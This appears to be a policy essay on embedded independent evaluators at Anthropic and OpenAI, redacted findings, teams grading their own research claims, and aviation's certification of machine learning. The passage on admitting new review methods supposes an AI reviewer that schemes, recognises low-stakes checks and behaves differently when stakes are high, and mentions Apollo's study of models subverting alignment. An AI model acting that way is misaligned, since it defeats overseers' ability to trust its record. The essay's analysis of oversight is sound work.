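According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

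Anthropic's conditions for independence are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These are stricter than DO-178C's, under which a programmer's colleague can be an independent verifier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for the two companies to invest at least $1 billion each over five years, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. There is also no settled way to fund them.

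OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the projects come close to checking alignment claims:

- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms).
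- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they may tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

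Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. An aviation authority can refuse a certificate, whereas METR can only publish. This limit is a serious weakness if a company acts in bad faith, though publication is still useful against honest mistakes.

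Redaction causes a more immediate problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might have read it differently, cannot see it.

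A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the material was too commercially sensitive to share, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), responded the same day, under the same title, by requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access for a second group would suit Level 4 claims well, since that group could check the first team's reading of the evidence while the company's secrets stayed protected.

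### Researchers who grade their own work

A team that chooses its own level has the same reason to choose a low one as a manufacturer whose software costs more at Level A. It can do so without lying, by interpreting a borderline result in favor of the lower level.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives an example of a borderline result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

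The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have learned how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can catch problems like this only if they see more than the public does. For its earlier review of the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

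Nobody could give that much attention to every claim, but random checks would help. If an outside reviewer regraded a random tenth of a company's Level 1 claims, a team that had under-graded ten of them would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The team should also have to list the decisions it expects each claim to support, so that the reviewer can dispute the list.

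Even when a claim is graded correctly, a team can do the minimum that its level requires. Zietsman distinguishes evidence that is present from evidence that is adequate. An instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" produces a record of a review, but doesn't specify what to look for or how to handle problems. AI researchers may be especially good at satisfying a list, as the models in Epoch's experiment were at raising their scores. A company could withhold part of the list and choose some of the tests after the team submitted its work. The team would then have to prepare for any reasonable test, which is close to doing the research properly.

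### How aviation treats machine learning

Aviation has the specification problem too. Suppose a neural network estimates the fuel in a tank from several noisy sensors. Its program multiplies the readings by thousands of stored numbers and adds up the results. Nearly the same instructions run for every input, so a few tests can achieve full statement coverage whether the training went well or badly. The network's behavior depends on the stored numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

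Regulators accept that the old methods don't fit. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one layer to the next. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes the agency's replacement, learning assurance. Developers define the network's operating conditions, then provide evidence about the data, the training and its performance in those conditions.

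The guidance is unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Developers know the objectives better than they know how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for doing so.

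The industry standard is a joint document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, set out a development process for it. According to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will have a narrow scope:

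- It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.
- The model must finish learning before it enters service.
- Developers still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and can't use the document if the result is higher than Level C.

The committee says it set the limit because the technology is new. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Neural network demonstrations by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel have stayed within the same limit, at Levels D and C, although the FAA has sponsored research on a Level A system.

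### Admitting new methods at low levels first

An AI company could introduce new ways of checking research in the same order. An AI reviewer might start with Level 1 claims, where a mistake wastes a few weeks, while people recheck a sample of its work. If it caught enough planted errors, the company could let it replace a human reviewer at Level 2, and later at Level 3. EASA similarly holds that the riskier it is to rely on an AI tool's unchecked output, the stricter the tool's qualification should be.

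Grading by stakes has a weakness in alignment research that it doesn't have in aviation, because a capable language model may be able to distinguish a low-stakes exercise from an important one. A network that estimates fuel can't detect whether engineers have classed it as Level C or Level A. Apollo Research reports that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. If an AI reviewer were scheming, a perfect record at Level 1 would be poor evidence of how it would behave at Level 4. The record is much better evidence of how well it would avoid honest mistakes at Level 4, provided the claims there are of a similar kind.

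The aviation industry can also wait, because manufacturers can go on using conventional software at Levels A and B while engineers learn what neural networks do at Level C. AI companies have no conventional method of showing that a model has no dangerous hidden goals. If they allowed new methods only up to Level 3, they would have to postpone some releases or restrict them enough that a mistake could not be catastrophic.
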